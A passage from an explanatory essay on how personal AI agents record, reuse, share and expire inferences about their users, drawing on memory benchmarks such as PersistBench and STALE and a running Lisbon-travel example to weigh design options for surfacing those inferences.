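- The agent writes the inference to storage.
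- It reuses the inference in another task.
- It applies the inference outside the context it came from.
- It passes the inference to another system.

The first sign is usually the easiest to detect, because software can log every write. Microsoft advises users of its VS Code editor to reserve persistent memory for lasting information and leave out temporary task status. A program could apply the same rule by labeling each inference with its task and requiring a reason to keep it after the task ends.

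Some systems, however, don't store memories as entries. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh (2026), in *Some Memories Must Fade*, train user facts into a small set of extra weights attached to a language model. For each new event, a separate controller decides whether to write it, how strongly and for how long. The memories are stored as numbers, so a memory page has no text to display. But the controller's decisions are explicit, so a designer could record each one in words as it happens.

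Reuse is slightly harder to detect. When the agent begins a new task, the software can check whether anything the agent reads carries an older task's label. This check misses guesses that affect the new task only through their results, as when the assistant later treats the Lisbon booking as evidence of what the user likes. To catch these, the booking record would have to note that the assistant, not the user, chose the distance.

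The third sign is harder, since deciding where a memory belongs takes judgement. Brian Del Rosario, the software engineer whose chatbot kept bringing up his divorce, had also told it he wanted to lose weight. It mentioned this when he asked for restaurants on holiday, when he didn't intend to diet. Another user in the same article had said he was a British expat, and the chatbot recommended a "proper pint", although he had moved to America for its dive bars.

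*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models make this mistake. The researchers gave 18 models memories about an invented user and a question from a different part of the user's life. A model failed if an irrelevant memory clearly distorted at least one of three answers. The median failure rate was 53%, and the rates ran from 4% for GPT-5.2 to 91% for a version of Qwen3. Memories about education distorted answers to health questions especially often. The researchers had searched for cases that made models fail, so ordinary conversations would go wrong less often. Still, the spread shows that the choice of model matters a great deal.

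Filtering memories more strictly prevents some failures but causes others. When the researchers raised the similarity a memory needed before the model could see it, the average failure rate fell from 50% to zero. But on questions where a memory was needed, failures rose from 20% to 97%, because the strictest filter had in effect switched memory off. The agent could instead use the memory and show it to the user when the context changes, for instance by writing "keeping to your diet" above the restaurant list. The user could then turn off the assumption for that trip without deleting the memory.

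Passing an inference to another party is easy to log but harder to undo than any other use of it. Once the Lisbon assistant has told a restaurant's booking agent that the user is vegetarian, correcting the memory page doesn't change the restaurant's copy. The software should check before it sends anything, and keep a list of recipients so it can send corrections later.

### Memories that go stale

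An inference can also be right when the agent stores it and become wrong later. If half the correct inferences of some kind become wrong within a year, an inference with a 10% chance of being wrong when stored has a 55% chance of being wrong a year later. The agent should therefore repeat the test as its inferences age.

Models often fail to notice the change, even when the user gives them the evidence. In *STALE*, Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026) built 400 scenarios in which a later remark quietly undermines an earlier one. For example, a user says they cycle to work every day and, months later, that they have broken a leg. The researchers hid the two conversations among unrelated ones and tested each model in three ways:

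1. They asked directly whether the old belief still held, as in "Does the user still commute by cycling?"
2. They made a request that took the old belief for granted, such as a maintenance plan for the bike the user rides every day.
3. They made an ordinary request that depended on the change, such as a commuting plan for the week.

Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best existing model in the study, passed 55.2% of the tests overall. When both remarks concerned the same attribute, such as where the user lives, it answered 92% of the direct questions correctly and handled 71% of the ordinary requests. But when a request took the outdated assumption for granted, it rejected that assumption only 30% of the time. It did worse on all three when a change in one thing affected another, as with the leg and the bike. So an agent can answer questions about what it remembers correctly and still act on the old belief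 later.

Part of the problem arises when the agent stores new information. When new evidence arrived, the memory system LightMem retrieved the outdated entry among its three closest matches in 60.5% of cases, but flagged only 3.3% of those entries for an update. Chao and colleagues built a prototype, CUPMEM, that marks each related memory at this stage as active, replaced, retired or unknown. With the small model GPT-4o-mini, CUPMEM raised the overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%. The gains were largest on direct questions and on requests that took an outdated belief for granted. On ordinary requests, it scored only 32% and 43% for the two kinds of change, lower than Gemini without CUPMEM, though GPT-4o-mini is a much weaker model.

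An assumption labeled "unknown" would be a good one to ask the user about. After the broken leg, the assistant has reason to doubt that the user still cycles but no reason to assume they take the bus. If it has to plan a commute, it can ask, and the user can answer in a few words.

Retiring one memory can also undermine others. *PACMI* (2026) tests chains in which one memory supports a second, from which the agent infers a third. In the Lisbon case, "works for a company that sends staff to conferences" supports "the employer pays", which supports "use the company card for travel". If the user changes jobs, all three need checking. The software can find the second and third only if it has recorded where each came from.

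### Expiry dates

An agent can let inferences expire without waiting for contrary evidence. Some participants in Monteiro and colleagues' study wanted information from a single task to expire this way.

The system in *Fortunate Recall* (Mullick and Tüzün, 2026) lowers the priority of some kinds of fact faster than others. It halves the priority of facts about identity and relationships every 19 days, of preferences every six days, and of practical arrangements every four. It treats a chronic illness much like identity but lets a bout of flu expire, and it gives a deadline more priority as the date approaches and none once it has passed. It also distinguishes a plan from a change, so "thinking about moving to London" doesn't replace "lives in Istanbul".

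Mullick and Tüzün set these half-lives by hand to make the right memories appear in searches, so the half-lives don't measure how long facts stay true. Relationships, for example, obviously last longer than 19 days. The separate categories seem to help. When the researchers replaced them with general rules, the system found the right information about as often, but made-up answers rose from 12.0% to 24.2%.

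Any table of lifetimes will still be wrong for many people. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh generated 909 synthetic histories, each covering roughly two to four years, in which facts stayed valid for between a day and ten years. A fact's content could explain at most 36% of the variation in how long it lasted, because the same fact might be permanent for one user and brief for another. The histories were artificial, and most names were replaced by placeholders such as "FRUIT_4", so real wording might predict lifetimes better. But "vegetarian" could plausibly mean a lifelong conviction or a one-month experiment, and only the user's later behaviour would show which.

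Some products apply a single time limit to every entry. GitHub deletes any fact or preference that its programming assistant, Copilot, has not used for 28 days, and may restart the count when Copilot validates and uses an entry. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a similar scheme, in which a memory fades with the time since the system last retrieved it. These rules remove unused entries, but they can preserve the errors that do the most harm. If an assistant wrongly inferred that its user was vegetarian and used that entry every week, the entry would never expire, and each use could add to the harm.

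Copilot's validation step reduces this risk for facts about code. In *Building an agentic memory system for GitHub Copilot*, GitHub (2026) explains that each memory cites specific places in the code, so Copilot can check them just before it relies on the memory. This works because the memory describes the code itself. An assistant can't confirm that a user is vegetarian by rereading two curry receipts. For preferences, GitHub says only that Copilot "uses its best judgment" about whether they still apply. A personal agent should therefore restart the clock on an inference when the user does something that supports it, such as ordering another vegetarian meal unprompted, and not just because the agent used the inference again.

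An expired entry also doesn't have to be deleted. *When Should LLM Agents Forget?* (2026) points out that keeping a memory too long can preserve outdated or sensitive information, while deleting it too early can remove context needed for safe personalisation. It recommends making retention and deletion auditable and, where possible, reversible. For the diet, the assistant could stop relying on the entry and ask about it before the next meal order. The user may want the entry about the separation gone for good, so the assistant should also offer to permanently delete it.

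### Matching the form to the inference

The table applies these points to the Lisbon assistant.

| Kind of inference | Example | How to show it |
|---|---|---|
| Transient, with little at stake | "Near" means a 15-minute walk | In a log that the user can search |
| Transient and consequential | The employer pays | In the payment request, or as a question before it |
| Persistent, with errors the user soon notices | The user likes short replies | On the memory page |
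| Persistent, with costly errors that are hard to notice | The user is vegetarian | In a notice at first use, with the evidence and buttons to accept or reject it, then on the memory page |
| Sensitive, or about someone else | The user has separated from a partner | On the memory page, with a question before the assistant shares it |
| Persistent, but old or contradicted | "Vegetarian", after a steak order | As a question the next time it affects something |

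People who want users to review every lasting inference would object to the third row, because the assistant uses the preference for short replies without approval. They could add that the system itself estimates p, L and n, so if it mistakes a damaging inference for a harmless one, the user may never see a notice. Their objection is even stronger for inferences that are accurate but unwelcome, which the test does not account for unless a rule covers them.

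Supporters of an editable summary would probably move the diet to the memory page and drop the notice. One notice does little harm, but an assistant that learns about food, travel, money and family could produce dozens that each pass the test. A designer could cap the number per week and show only the highest-scoring ones. If the designer found from logs that most users read the page every few days, r for the page would rise and many notices would become unnecessary.

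People who want the assistant to ask only when the answer is worth the interruption would object to the rule about sharing the separation, because a user who is happy to tell hotels about it would have to answer a question whose answer the assistant could predict. They might prefer to set L very high and use the calculation to decide whether to ask. The two approaches agree in most cases, but they differ when the assistant is confident and wrong, because the rule would still make it ask.

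People who want users to review actions would accept the payment request but object to a separate notice about the diet. They would wait until the assistant was about to order a meal and include the assumption in its request for approval. For the hotel breakfast, the two approaches differ little, because the separate notice also appears when the assumption is first used. They differ more if the assistant only recommends restaurants. It might leave out every steakhouse for a year without ordering anything, so the user would have no action to approve and no way to notice the missing restaurants.
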